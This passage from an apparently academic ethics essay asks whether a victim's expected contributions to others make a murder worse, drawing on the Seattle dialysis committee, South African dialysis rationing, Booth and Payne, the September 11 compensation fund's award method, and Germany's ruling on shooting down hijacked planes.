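The 2019 study would give a jealous outsider no good excuse for murdering a field's leading scientist on the grounds that he expected the field to improve. The study is weak evidence for that expectation because it does not count the papers the scientist would have written. Even if the outsider were right about the field, he would have no better excuse than someone who kills the dependant to save others the cost of caring for him. The outsider could also have brought his new ideas into the field while the scientist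 was alive.

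## The Seattle dialysis committee: choosing patients by expected contribution

A robber who shoots a stranger doesn't know what the stranger would have done for other people, but in the early 1960s, a committee of seven in Seattle had to estimate this for patients who needed dialysis, knowing that those it turned down would die. The committee was choosing whom to save, not whom to kill, so its decisions can't show whether one murder is worse than another. They do show what can happen when people try to measure contributions.

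Until 1960, dialysis machines could clean the blood of patients with kidney failure, but each session damaged their blood vessels, so doctors could use the machines only for short emergencies. That year Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine at the University of Washington, solved this problem with a U-shaped plastic tube that stayed in the patient's arm. Treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient. Shana Alexander (1962) reported in *Life* magazine that kidney disease was killing about 100,000 Americans a year, of whom about 2,000 were suitable for the new treatment. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center expected to be treating ten patients by the end of 1962.

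### How the committee chose

The local medical society appointed a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon to the committee. They worked without pay, kept their names secret and knew the patients only by number. A panel of doctors first removed anyone medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and also advised the committee to exclude children and people over 45. The members then limited the programme to residents of Washington state, because state taxes had helped to pay for the research. This rule eliminated their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

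About one in four of the remaining candidates could get a place. To choose among them, the members agreed to consider age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential. They had seriously discussed drawing straws instead, and the surgeon was almost ready to vote for it.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates. A woman from Walla Walla would have had to move her family to Seattle, which her husband couldn't afford. A chemist and an accountant had the best education, and the housewife on the committee thought this mattered if the group still wanted the men with "the highest potential of service to society". An aircraft worker had six children but was already too ill to work. A small businessman had three children and was active in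 his church, which the surgeon took as a sign of character. After an hour and a half, the committee chose the aircraft worker and the businessman.

The members therefore passed over the two men whose education suggested that they had the most to offer strangers. Children seem to have counted for more. The labour leader compared the candidates' wives, arguing that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. The surgeon asked how anyone could be sure of that. The labour leader was in effect subtracting what a new husband might provide, just as we have to allow for a successor when we estimate the loss of a scientist's work.

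Some of the personal questions had a medical purpose. Patients had to keep to a strict diet, care for a permanent open wound and spend two nights a week attached to a machine. The labour leader wanted patients with willpower, because someone who gave up after three months would have used a place that could have saved another person. He said that a man's job, education and wealth meant nothing to him, but he thought that religion showed character and that a large family would keep a man going. Churchgoing could therefore help a candidate because it suggested he would survive or because members thought it showed merit, and they didn't have to say which.

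The committee members also had no agreed way to compare different contributions. The lawyer believed in theory that a man's contribution to society should decide whether he was chosen, but he doubted he would rank a great painting or a symphony above the needs of a woman with six children. Alexander asked whether the better candidate was the man who could contribute most or the man whose death would leave society with the greatest burden. Judging by the committee's record, she wrote, a man had a better chance of being chosen if he had many children and no money.

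University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* reports an estimate by Christopher Blagg, a former director of the kidney centre, that the committee considered about 80 medically suitable people between 1962 and 1967, accepting 60 and rejecting 20. Most people with kidney failure never reached the committee because rules about age, health and residence excluded them.

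### The criticism and the end of rationing

Alexander's article made the committee notorious. According to *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America* (Ross 2012), bioethicists called the committee a "God panel" and condemned its decisions as discriminatory. Ross writes that it chose patients mainly by "social worth", meaning their expected contribution to society, although Alexander's account of the meetings is more mixed. Other critics complained that the committee's middle-class members were selecting people like themselves.

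The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity (2006) cites a critic's remark that the committee would have rejected Henry David Thoreau for his eccentricities. Thoreau had no wife or children, earned little and once went to jail for refusing to pay a tax. Most of his influence came after his death, through his books. Even a committee free of snobbery that honestly tried to save the people who would contribute most would probably have turned him down.

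Blagg defends the committee by arguing that machines and money were too scarce to treat everyone, so somebody had to choose. That is true, but a lottery could also have filled the 60 places. To defend the committee's list of factors, he would have to show that the people it chose were likely to do more for others, or to cope better with the treatment, than 60 people picked at random. Ross reports that in a later review 71 percent of dialysis patients aged 18 to 64 were unemployed. The figure does not test the committee's predictions, because those patients did not go through Seattle's selection, but it suggests that a patient's old job was a poor guide to the work they would do after treatment.

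In 1964 the age limit excluded a 16-year-old girl who had about four months to live. The engineer Albert Babb, a friend of her father, worked evenings and weekends with his team and in three months built a machine she could use at home. The machine led to cheaper treatment for many other people. Babb's reason for helping her had nothing to do with her usefulness, and no committee comparing the candidates' futures could have foreseen this benefit.

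In 1967 a federal committee led by the kidney specialist Carl Gottschalk recommended that the government pay for treatment. Congress agreed in 1972 and passed Public Law 92-603, which extended coverage to almost everyone with permanent kidney failure. About 10,000 Americans were then on dialysis, which cost $280 million a year. By 2008 there were 382,000, and the annual cost was $39.5 billion. Congress had removed the need to choose between kidney patients, but the money spent on them could not be spent on anything else.

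### Rationing in South Africa

Countries with less money continued to choose which patients received dialysis. In *The dangers of rationing dialysis treatment*, Moosa and Kidd (2006) reviewed the decisions of a South African hospital committee that assessed 2,442 patients between 1988 and 2003. The committee did not offer treatment to 52.7 percent of them. Patients were most likely to be offered treatment if they were aged 20 to 40, white, employed, married, free of diabetes and living near a dialysis centre. Moosa and Kidd concluded that social and economic factors had influenced the decisions more than medical ones. Almost 60 percent of patients, presumably of those turned down, did not get treatment for reasons related to poverty.

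The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity reports from the study that the committee accepted 55 percent of employed patients but only 7 percent of unemployed ones. It accepted 75 percent of white patients, 44 percent of mixed-race patients and 43 percent of black patients. ProPublica, whose reporter Sheri Fink sat in on the committee's meetings in 2010, wrote that white patients had been nearly four times more likely to get a place. That figure fits a comparison of odds, but the acceptance rate for white patients was about 1.7 times that of either other group.

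Rafique Moosa, who worked at the hospital, told Fink that the committee used to ask of each patient, "of what benefit can he be to the society?" Apartheid law had kept black South Africans out of many schools and jobs, so a committee that preferred patients with good jobs would have favoured white patients even if none of its members was prejudiced. The injustice that had limited what people could contribute would then also have reduced their chance of survival.

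The hospital later helped write new guidelines based mainly on whether a patient was fit for a transplant, which would free the dialysis place for someone else. The ethicists who advised on them argued that medical staff should not judge who contributes most, partly because they would often be wrong. For instance, a former prisoner might have been wrongly convicted, and someone without children might be raising a relative's children.

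Moosa, Maree and colleagues (2016), in *Use of the 'Accountability for Reasonableness' Approach to Improve Fairness*, studied the next 1,101 patients the committee assessed, between 2008 and 2015. It accepted 25.2 percent of them. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that race no longer made a difference, but employed patients still had almost five times the odds of acceptance that unemployed patients had, and each dependent child raised a patient's odds by about a third. In 115 of the 825 refusals, the main recorded reason was that the patient was not the family's breadwinner. The hospital had invited members of the public to join the committee, but they found the responsibility too daunting.

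These figures do not prove that the committee was still rewarding usefulness. *Disparities in dialysis allocation* (Kilonzo, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that unemployment also reduced patients' chances at another Cape Town hospital, where having dependants made no clear difference. Patients there had to show they could pay for regular transport to the unit, which is harder without a job. At a third South African hospital, 79 percent of the 761 patients referred between 2012 and 2020 went untreated, and *Transplantation Improves Patient Survival in a PD-first Program in South Africa* lists poor socioeconomic status among the reasons.

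Ignoring contributions also had a drawback. Fink describes Karen MacPherson, a 43-year-old widow who was the only earner for her three children. The Seattle committee might well have favoured her, but the South African committee refused her because she was obese, which makes a transplant less likely to succeed. Her family buried her two weeks after the meeting Fink attended. Yet the same committee had made an exception to the guidelines for a 59-year-old woman with heart failure who had volunteered for years in the hospital's patient-support group. The social worker called her "my left and my right hand". It is hard to tell whether the staff were thinking of her future help or were grateful for what she had done.

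### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest many people dislike selecting patients this way. Mogensen cites a 1992 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Philip Tetlock, who asked people to rate reasons for giving someone priority on a scale from −8 (extremely inappropriate) to +8 (extremely appropriate). Contributions to the community averaged −2.18, a mildly negative rating. The rating may not be only about medicine, because Skitka and Tetlock say in *Providing Public Assistance* (1993) that their earlier research covered low-income housing as well as a drug for AIDS patients.

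Opposition was stronger in the Australian survey by John McKie and Jeff Richardson mentioned earlier, although far fewer people strongly objected to priority for parents of young children. Respondents may have been thinking of the children, who would suffer a serious loss and can be identified without guesswork.

In a follow-up to the Australian survey, support for giving priority to high taxpayers rose significantly when the question described the benefits to others as certain, identifiable and related to health. Some respondents also doubted that the government would spend the extra tax money well. Part of the opposition may therefore come from doubt that the benefits would ever arrive. That objection would not apply to the researcher's 25 patients, whose deaths are stipulated in the example.

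### Why equality does not explain the resistance

Mogensen argues that the standard theories of equality don't support the common objection that putting useful patients first is unfair because everyone is equal. In his four-person example, shown in full in the table, treatment would give either Arkady or Baruq 2 units of well-being, and treating Arkady would also give Cathy and Desmond 1 unit each.

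| | Arkady | Baruq | Cathy | Desmond | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.58 |
| Treat Arkady | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Treat Baruq | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.50 |

To find the Gini coefficient, we add up the gaps in well-being between every pair of people and divide by the number of people times their total well-being. A score of zero means perfect equality. If we treat Arkady, the six gaps (4, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 0) add up to 16, so the coefficient is 16 / (4 × 10) = 0.40. If we treat Baruq, the gaps also add up to 16, but total well-being is only 8, so the coefficient is 16 / (4 × 8) = 0.50.

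Treating Arkady is therefore more equal on this measure only because it produces more well-being. Other measures of inequality give different results. Someone who cares about the absolute gaps would call the two outcomes equally unequal, and someone who looks only at the gap between the best off and the worst off would prefer treating Baruq, which leaves a gap of 4 instead of 5.

Luck egalitarians object only to inequalities that come from luck, and a talent for surgery depends heavily on luck. But if doctors toss a coin between two patients, luck decides who lives, and few people call that inegalitarian. One could answer that a coin toss is acceptable only when the reasons on each side are equally strong. Mogensen replies that this assumes what is in dispute, because Cathy and Desmond also have something to lose.

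The political philosopher Michael Walzer held that different goods should be distributed by different principles, and medical care by need alone. But need gives no basis for choosing between patients who need treatment equally. A health service could also count only benefits to health, for example giving priority to surgeons but not to entrepreneurs, so that medical care would still serve medical ends.

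In *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, Persad and du Toit reject the related defence that health officials should look after health and leave everything else to other departments. They imagine a health ministry that introduces a foreign insect-eating species to reduce malaria, although the damage to nature outweighs the gain. The environment ministry, with equally narrow aims, then pays to exterminate the species. Persad and du Toit accept that a doctor may owe special loyalty to the patient in front of her, but they think the people who set policy for a whole country have no such duty to particular patients.

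A last group of theories holds that equality concerns how citizens relate to each other rather than how much each one has. On this view, perhaps giving priority to more useful people treats everyone else as second-class citizens. Mogensen objects that if it does, something else about the policy must explain why. For example, if two people run a market stall together and one pockets all the profits, he fails to treat his partner as an equal, but only because he has taken more than his fair share.

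### Usefulness and the appearance of merit

Mogensen notices an exception to that last objection. If I simply tell you that you are beneath me, I fail to treat you as an equal, and we don't need to find some further unfairness to explain why. He thinks giving priority to useful patients is similarly objectionable because of the message it conveys.

He argues that a practice can take on a meaning by resembling a better-known one, whatever its designers intend. Suppose a cartoonist draws Britain's finance minister as a monster, and the drawing happens to look like Goya's painting of Saturn eating his son. Viewers who know the painting will see a minister devouring people in his care. Similarly, priority for surgeons and high earners resembles the familiar idea that talented, hard-working people deserve more. In Britain, free medical care is also a sign of equal citizenship. Aneurin Bevan, the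 minister who created the National Health Service, opposed charging the well-off because he feared a two-standard service. Priority for the useful would therefore imply that some citizens deserve more of something they all have as equals.

This fits the Australian survey, since people don't usually think of having a small child as proof of talent or hard work. It fits the follow-up less well, because people were more willing to accept priority for high taxpayers when the benefits were certain, even though certainty doesn't make that priority look any less like a reward for success.

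The Seattle committee is a more serious problem for Mogensen's view. In 1962 Americans had nothing like the NHS, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, was three years away. If the insult depends on citizens' equal claim to treatment, it is unclear why so many Americans found the committee insulting. Mogensen could reply that the committee itself gave taxpayers a special claim to the machines. But a simpler explanation is that, whoever owns the machines, people resent having strangers inspect their income, marriage and character to decide whether they are worth saving.

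Mogensen calls objections like his, to the message a policy sends, both powerful and flimsy. They are powerful because people care a great deal about their status, which affects their self-respect, happiness and health. He considers them flimsy because the message depends on social conventions, and the objection fails where the convention does not exist. If the message is the only thing wrong with a useful policy, we have a reason to change the message rather than give up the policy. Mogensen would not want Britain to stop treating health care as a citizen's right, but he would welcome a society that talked less about merit.

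He leaves open how much an insulting message should weigh against the policy's benefits. Avoiding the insult seems more important if two patients are otherwise equal and one would pay slightly more tax. But if one is a surgeon who is about to save five people, it is hard to believe that the five should die so that nobody feels demeaned. The objection also applies to the public body that does the ranking, and doesn't reduce the other people's loss. So even if it explains what was wrong in Seattle, it gives us no reason to ignore the deaths of the researcher's patients when we judge a murderer.

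### Health workers in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments openly gave some people priority because others needed their help. In March 2020, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues recommended in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tests, vaccines and intensive care go first to frontline health workers and others who kept essential services running. They wrote that these workers should have priority because they were important to the pandemic response, not because they were worth more. When vaccines arrived that December, American advisers put health workers in the first group with residents of long-term care homes. Britain put frontline health and care workers in the second group, with people aged 80 and over. The World Health Organization still listed frontline health workers among its high-priority groups when it revised its vaccine advice in 2023.

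This priority requires much less guesswork than Seattle's list did. A hospital knows who works on its wards and roughly how many patients will go without care if those workers fall ill. It does not have to compare a nurse's character with a chemist's, or predict what either will achieve in 20 years. Replacements are also scarcest when they are most needed. A cleaner on an infectious ward can qualify alongside a consultant, so the policy does not look much like a reward for talent and, on Mogensen's account, should cause less resentment.

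The contribution has to come in time, however. Suppose a surge of infections lasts six weeks. A vaccine might keep a nurse at work throughout, but a nurse who needs a ventilator might take eight weeks to recover. Each may help thousands of patients over a career, but only the vaccinated nurse could help during the surge. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines reject priority for health workers partly for this reason. They also raise the concern that these workers might take all the ventilators and leave none for anyone else.

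There are reasons to vaccinate nurses first besides their usefulness. They are more exposed to infection, so they may need the vaccine more, and society may owe them something for accepting that danger. These reasons can favor different people. A nurse who caught the disease at work and can never return has a strong claim to gratitude but can no longer help future patients. A laboratory technician who works alone may be essential but face little risk. Support for giving health workers priority in the pandemic therefore doesn't show that people accept contribution as a reason in itself, although the technician's case comes close to testing whether they do.

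### Private donors and lives in rich countries

Mogensen thinks that private donors can consider usefulness more freely than a public health service can. A donor might prefer to treat parasitic worms in India rather than in Africa because India's economy is growing faster, so extra work by healthy people there will produce more wealth in the long run. The donor and the possible recipients do not share a health service that promises them equal citizenship, so the choice breaks no such promise. If the policy still makes us uneasy, he suggests, we may be giving it a meaning it does not have in this setting, like Western travellers disturbed by the swastikas on Buddhist temples in Korea.

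More controversially, the philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote in his 2013 doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future that saving a life in a rich country is plausibly substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that rich countries produce more innovation and their workers are more economically productive, so saving a life there may have larger effects on the rest of the world and on later generations.

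Critics found this appalling. Émile Torres, a former longtermist, has repeatedly cited the passage as evidence that longtermism values people in rich countries above people in poor ones. Defenders reply that Beckstead was comparing the effects of saving people, not their moral worth, and that other things are far from equal. If saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and $500,000 in a rich one, a donor would have reason to give in the rich country only if they believed each life saved there did 100 times as much good.

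This answers the charge that Beckstead was telling people to donate to rich countries, but his argument would still favour saving the person in the rich country if the costs were the same. The estimate of the benefits is also doubtful. A worker in a rich country produces more largely because of the machines, laws and colleagues around her. If she dies, somebody else may take over the job and produce nearly as much, so her employer's output would greatly overstate what others lose. Most of the benefits in Beckstead's argument are also remote and hard to predict, unlike those of a nurse's work during an outbreak.

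Mogensen's theory may support the critics. If a practice can be insulting because it resembles a well-known insulting one, a Western donor's ranking of lives by productivity may be insulting because it reminds people of colonial governments that treated Africans and Asians as inferior. People in Britain and Kenya share that history, so the ranking could be insulting even though they don't share a health service, at least when a charity publishes its reasons. A donor who kept the reasons private would insult nobody. Anyone who thinks that donor still does wrong needs an objection that doesn't depend on insult, such as the unfairness of making someone's chance of rescue depend on the economy they were born into.

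## A murder trial and a compensation fund: how the law counts what the victim would have done

Unlike the Seattle committee, which had to decide whom to save, courts and compensation funds deal with deaths that have already happened. For the same death, a criminal court may decide how severely to punish the killer, and a civil court or a fund may decide how much money the survivors should get. What the victim would have done for other people can greatly affect the amount of money, but American judges have disagreed about whether it may affect the punishment.

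### Victims who were "assets to their community"

In 1983 two men robbed and murdered Irvin and Rose Bronstein, aged 78 and 75, in their home in Baltimore. One of them, John Booth, was a neighbour whom the couple could have identified. Before the jury sentenced Booth, the prosecutor read a victim impact statement, which a state official had written after interviewing the family. It described the Bronsteins' 53-year marriage, their many friends, their son's inability to sleep, and their funeral, which was described as the largest in the funeral home's history. The jury sentenced Booth to death for killing Mr Bronstein and to life imprisonment for killing Mrs Bronstein.

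In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the death sentence by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion argued that a murderer often knows nothing about the victim's family, so their suffering may have no bearing on his guilt. It added that some families describe their grief better than others, and some victims leave no family. To answer evidence about the victim, the defence might have to attack the victim's character, which would turn the hearing into a "mini-trial" of the dead person. In a footnote, the majority rejected the idea that killers deserve more punishment if their victims "were assets to their community".

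Under this ruling, a jury deciding whether to execute the researcher's killer would not normally hear about the 25 patients. The ruling made an exception for facts directly related to the circumstances of the crime. If a rival manufacturer had murdered the researcher to keep a new drug off the market, the jury would need to know about the drug to understand the motive.

Justice Byron White, dissenting, saw no reason to forbid a state from considering the particular harm a murder causes to the victim's family and the rest of society. His position comes close to allowing lost contributions to count.

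### Unique, but not more valuable

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled its earlier decision four years later, in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Pervis Payne had stabbed 28-year-old Charisse Christopher and her two-year-old daughter, Lacie, to death. Her three-year-old son, Nicholas, barely survived. At the sentencing hearing, Payne's parents, his girlfriend and a psychologist spoke about his good qualities. The prosecution called the children's grandmother, who said that Nicholas cried for his mother and sister. The jury sentenced Payne to death, and the Court upheld the sentence.

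Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered the worry about admired victims by writing that prosecutors generally offer such evidence to show each victim's "uniqueness as an individual human being", not to show that the killer of a devoted parent deserves death while the killer of a "reprobate" does not. He cited a 1989 case in which the victim was unemployed, mentally handicapped and perhaps not, in most people's eyes, a significant contributor to society.

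This answer is only partly convincing. If every victim is unique, uniqueness cannot make one murder worse than another. The evidence might still correct an imbalance when the jury has heard a lot about the defendant as a person and almost nothing about the victim. But Rehnquist also wanted prosecutors to be able to show the loss to the family and to society. That loss varies, so this second reason, unlike the first, does not treat all victims as equals.

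Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that jurors already know that every person is unique. He concluded that evidence about how victims differ could only serve to mark some of them "as more worthy of protection than others". He also pointed out that a robber who murdered a shop assistant could not ask for mercy on the ground that the victim turned out to be immoral. If prosecutors can use a victim's good qualities, evidence about the victim's character can count against a killer but not in his favour. The same asymmetry appeared in the earlier suggestion that the researcher's contributions might make a murder worse but the dependant's burdens could not make one less bad.

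Justice David Souter, who voted with the majority, tried to connect the survivors' loss to the killer's guilt. He argued that every murderer knows his victim is a particular person who probably has loved ones, so he can foresee that somebody will suffer. Souter imagined a robber who kills a stranger in the street. The victim turns out to be a minister whose wife and daughter are watching from a parked car. Souter thought that evidence of the actual harm shows what the robber had chosen to risk.

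But a robber who shot the recluse in the same street would have taken the same risk. The minister's work and family make a difference only if we also punish people for how things turn out. The law often does this. Justice Antonin Scalia gave the example of a bank robber who aims at a guard and pulls the trigger. He may face execution if the guard dies, but not if the gun misfires, although his intention is the same.

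*Payne* left states free to exclude the evidence, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor stressed that the Court was not saying they should admit it. The decision did not address *Booth*'s ban on relatives telling the jury what sentence they wanted.

### What jurors do with the evidence

Research on whether victim impact evidence changes sentences has had mixed results. In an experiment that Raymond Paternoster and Jerome Deise published in 2011, people eligible to serve on capital juries watched a video of a real sentencing hearing. Those whose video included this evidence felt more sympathy for the victim and more anger, and were more likely to choose a death sentence. For a 2003 study, Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells interviewed people who had served on capital juries in South Carolina. Jurors who had heard victim impact evidence tended to admire the victim more, but there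 was little sign that this affected the sentence.

The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because its participants were randomly assigned to see the testimony or not. However, they knew that nobody would die because of their answers. Real jurors also learn a lot about the victim during the trial, so a relative's testimony at sentencing may tell them little new.

Juries and prosecutors may also rank victims without any such testimony. In the 1980s the Supreme Court considered a study of Georgia murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. After allowing for many other differences, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for people charged with killing white victims as for those charged with killing black victims. Stevens had this danger in mind when he compared rewarding a victim's good reputation with seeking the death penalty only when the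 victim is white.

### Police officers and presidents

Some laws openly set heavier penalties for killing certain people. When Booth was sentenced, Maryland juries could impose the death penalty only if they found at least one of ten aggravating circumstances, and the first was that the victim was a law enforcement officer on duty. Federal law authorised it for assassinating the president, a member of Congress or a Supreme Court justice. White and Stevens disagreed about victim impact evidence, but both thought these laws were acceptable.

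The laws apply regardless of how useful the victim was. Maryland's rule covered a lazy officer as well as an excellent one, but it didn't cover a surgeon who saved far more lives, or the excellent officer after retirement. If someone kills a president, the vice president takes over at once, so much of the work continues. But the killer has still removed someone voters chose and made the office more dangerous to hold.

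The laws are therefore better described as protecting an office than as grading victims. But we protect police officers partly because of what policing does for everyone else. Contributions do affect these penalties, although the legislature considers an occupation as a whole in advance instead of asking a jury to judge one person's usefulness afterwards. Stevens thought this difference was crucial, because such a law warns potential killers and applies to all of them in the same way.

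A legislature could extend the idea to other useful jobs. In 2018, England and Wales doubled the maximum sentence for common assault on emergency workers. The law covers nurses and doctors providing health services as well as police officers. It would be much harder to write a law that protected the researcher more than a colleague who worked just as hard but never discovered anything.

### How the September 11 fund calculated its awards

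Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund eleven days after the attacks of 2001. Families who accepted its money gave up most of their rights to sue the airlines and others. The government appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, as special master to decide the awards. Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, in *Final Report of the Special Master*, published in 2004, describe a method that comes down to this:

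award = lost earnings and benefits + fixed sums for suffering − insurance and other payments

The fund based its calculation of lost earnings on what the victim had recently earned. It normally counted no more than $231,000 a year, which only the top 2 percent of earners exceeded. It subtracted taxes and what the victim would have spent on himself or herself, because the survivors would not have received that money. It then projected the remainder over an average working life, allowing for pay rises and usually a 3 percent risk of unemployment. Finally, it reduced the total to its present value, since money paid today can earn interest.

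The fixed sums were $250,000 for the victim's own suffering and lost enjoyment of life, plus $100,000 each for a spouse and every dependant. The officials who wrote the rules did not think they could justify finding that one victim or family had suffered more than another. They made exceptions in only 75 cases, such as when a victim had survived for days or months. The law also required Feinberg to deduct life insurance, pensions and similar payments, which reduced death awards by about $856,000 on average. He did not deduct gifts from charities.

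The fund paid the families of 2,880 people who died. Awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, with an average of $2.08 million and a median of $1.68 million. Dividing the report's totals by the number of claims gives the average award at each income level.

| Victim's yearly income | Families | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | $0.79 million |
| Under $25,000 | 163 | $1.10 million |
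| $25,000 to $99,999 | 1,591 | $1.52 million |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 633 | $2.30 million |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 310 | $3.39 million |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 89 | $4.75 million |
| $1 million to $1,999,999 | 52 | $5.67 million |
| $2 million or more | 25 | $6.29 million |

The awards varied much less than the incomes. The highest earners made at least 80 times as much as anyone in the second row, but their families received less than six times as much on average.

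### Awards for the researcher and the recluse

Suppose that the researcher and the recluse both died in the attacks at 40. Neither had a spouse or dependants, and each left one surviving parent. The researcher earned $50,000 a year after tax. The recluse earned $150,000 after tax by trading shares from home, but he made his profits at the expense of other traders, who would otherwise have earned the same money and paid the same taxes. His work therefore still brought no net benefit to other people.

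The fund's actual rates depended on the victim's age, income and household. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that both would have worked another 20 years and spent 60 percent of their income on themselves, and that future pay rises exactly offset the reduction to present value.

| | Researcher | Recluse |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income after tax | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| After 3 percent for unemployment | $48,500 | $145,500 |
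| After 60 percent for own spending | $19,400 | $58,200 |
| Over 20 years | $388,000 | $1,164,000 |
| Plus fixed sum | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Less life insurance | $100,000 | $0 |
| Award | $538,000 | $1,414,000 |

The recluse's parent receives more than two and a half times as much as the researcher's. The calculation excludes the patients' 1,000 years because the patients were not the researcher's family, and the fund did not try to measure what strangers had lost. The fund paid much more when a family had depended on the victim. If the researcher had left a spouse and two dependent children, and would have spent only 20 percent of the income personally, the award before deducting insurance would have been $1,326,000.

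Even within a family, earnings can be a poor measure of what someone contributed. The fund counted the value of cooking, child care and repairs done by homemakers and retired people. For victims with paid jobs, it generally did so only if the family showed extraordinary circumstances. To avoid a bias against women, it applied men's longer average working lives and faster pay growth to everyone. Families of women who were killed still received an average of $1.44 million, compared with $2.28 million for families of men, partly because the calculation began with each victim's actual earnings.

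Average awards by occupation are even further from any plausible ranking of how much the victims did for strangers that morning. Families of fire department victims received $1.64 million on average, while families of people in finance, banking, insurance and accounting received $2.46 million. Pay does not explain the whole difference, because generous survivors' pensions reduced the firefighters' awards.

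### The same amount for every family

By the time he finished, Feinberg had come to doubt that awards should differ between families. A firefighter's widow would ask him why she was getting less than a stockbroker's widow, and why he was demeaning her husband's life. Families whose life insurance reduced their awards complained that they were being penalized for having planned ahead. Feinberg and colleagues conclude that giving every eligible family the same amount might be better, because it would be quicker, require less speculation about the careers victims would have had, and perhaps cause less resentment.

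Mogensen's account of insulting messages helps explain the widow's complaint. A compensation payment looks like a price for the person who died, even though it isn't meant as one, especially when the government pays different amounts for people killed in the same attack. Feinberg could explain that he was measuring lost income, but families still compared the amounts.

The drawback of equal payments is that a sum that would support a waiter's family for many years might not cover a banker's mortgage and school fees for long. The banker's family has lost more income, even if we may feel less sympathy for them. Feinberg also recognised that families with exceptional needs would ask for more, and that Congress would probably choose a modest amount. He mentioned the $250,000 that the government already paid when a police officer or firefighter died on duty, but those families kept their right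 to sue. He thought a small equal payment should not require families to give up that right.

Sebok, a law professor, argued in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups* (2004) that equal payments would probably have made the fund much less successful. Of the families who might have sued, 97 percent joined the fund instead. If the fund had divided the same total equally, every family would have received $2.08 million. On average, families of victims with incomes under $100,000 would have gained and the others would have lost. The families who lost most would have had the strongest reason to go to court, where they could claim the victim's full earnings.

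This is a good argument for varying the awards when a fund replaces lawsuits, but it doesn't show that equal payments are wrong in general. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Feinberg ran a fund that paid the same amount for each person killed. The money came from donors, and nobody had to give up a lawsuit to receive it. Congress did not adopt his suggestion for September 11, and the reopened September 11th Victim Compensation Fund still calculates each award individually.

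### Passengers with less than an hour to live

The September 11 attacks also led Germany to consider when a state may kill innocent people to save others. A law that took effect in 2005 allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers were going to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in February 2006.

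Suppose such a plane has 100 passengers who will die within the hour, and is about to kill 1,000 people on the ground who would each live another 40 years. Shooting it down would take at most 100 hours of life from the passengers in total and save 40,000 years. But the court held that the state could not shoot the plane down, because it would be treating innocent passengers as objects by using their deaths to save others. The judges also rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because the constitution protects human life and dignity equally, however long a person has left to live.

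The court's principle supports giving Old the same protection as Young. It does not show that their murders would be equally wrong, since the court was deciding what a government may authorise, not how severely to punish murderers. The court left open whether a pilot who shot down the plane anyway would be guilty of a crime. It also held that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, because they would be responsible for the danger. The ruling does not address the loss of contributions to other people, since it is about how much life the passengers would lose.

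The American fund did take remaining years into account. Families of men in their thirties received $2.79 million on average, and families of men over 70 received about $600,000. If these amounts measured how much protection a person deserves, the fund would conflict with the German ruling.

### Repairing a loss and answering a wrong

We can reconcile the two if compensation and punishment have different purposes. Compensation is for survivors' losses, so it depends on what they have lost. Punishment is for the wrong done to the victim, which on the equal wrongness thesis does not depend on the victim's age or usefulness. A Californian court quoted in *Booth* made a similar distinction when it said that a family's grief matters to civil damages but not to the proper purposes of sentencing.

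The fund fits this reading well. The hijackers murdered the waiter and the banker in the same attack, and the difference between their families' awards is not evidence that one murder was worse. Taxpayers, who had done nothing wrong, paid for the lost income. The law prohibited Feinberg from considering who was liable or adding punitive damages. In ordinary civil cases, too, a careless driver who kills a young banker may owe much more than someone who murders a pensioner.

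*Payne* fits a strict separation less well, because it allows juries to consider the survivors' loss when they choose a punishment. Someone who prefers that separation can say, as Stevens did, that the case was wrongly decided. But sentences for many other crimes, including theft, depend on the size of the loss, so we would need a special reason to exclude losses only from sentencing for murder.

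Another possibility is that a murderer also wrongs Nicholas, who has lost his mother and sister. The sentence could then punish that wrong too, and the survivors' loss would aggravate an already wrong act. But it would be hard to limit this reasoning to the family. If the killer knew that the researcher had 25 patients whom nobody else could help, the patients' loss would be at least as foreseeable as a child's grief, and they too would have a complaint against him.

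Even so, a death sentence is a poor way to reflect the patients' loss. On the earlier illustrative scale, that loss makes the murder 10 percent worse. A judge choosing between prison terms could add a few years for it, but a jury choosing between life imprisonment and death can't make such a small adjustment. If the patients' loss decides the jury's choice, the killer is executed because of something that might otherwise have justified only a slightly longer sentence. So we can believe that lost contributions make some murders worse and still think the Court in *Booth* was right to keep evidence of them from the jury.
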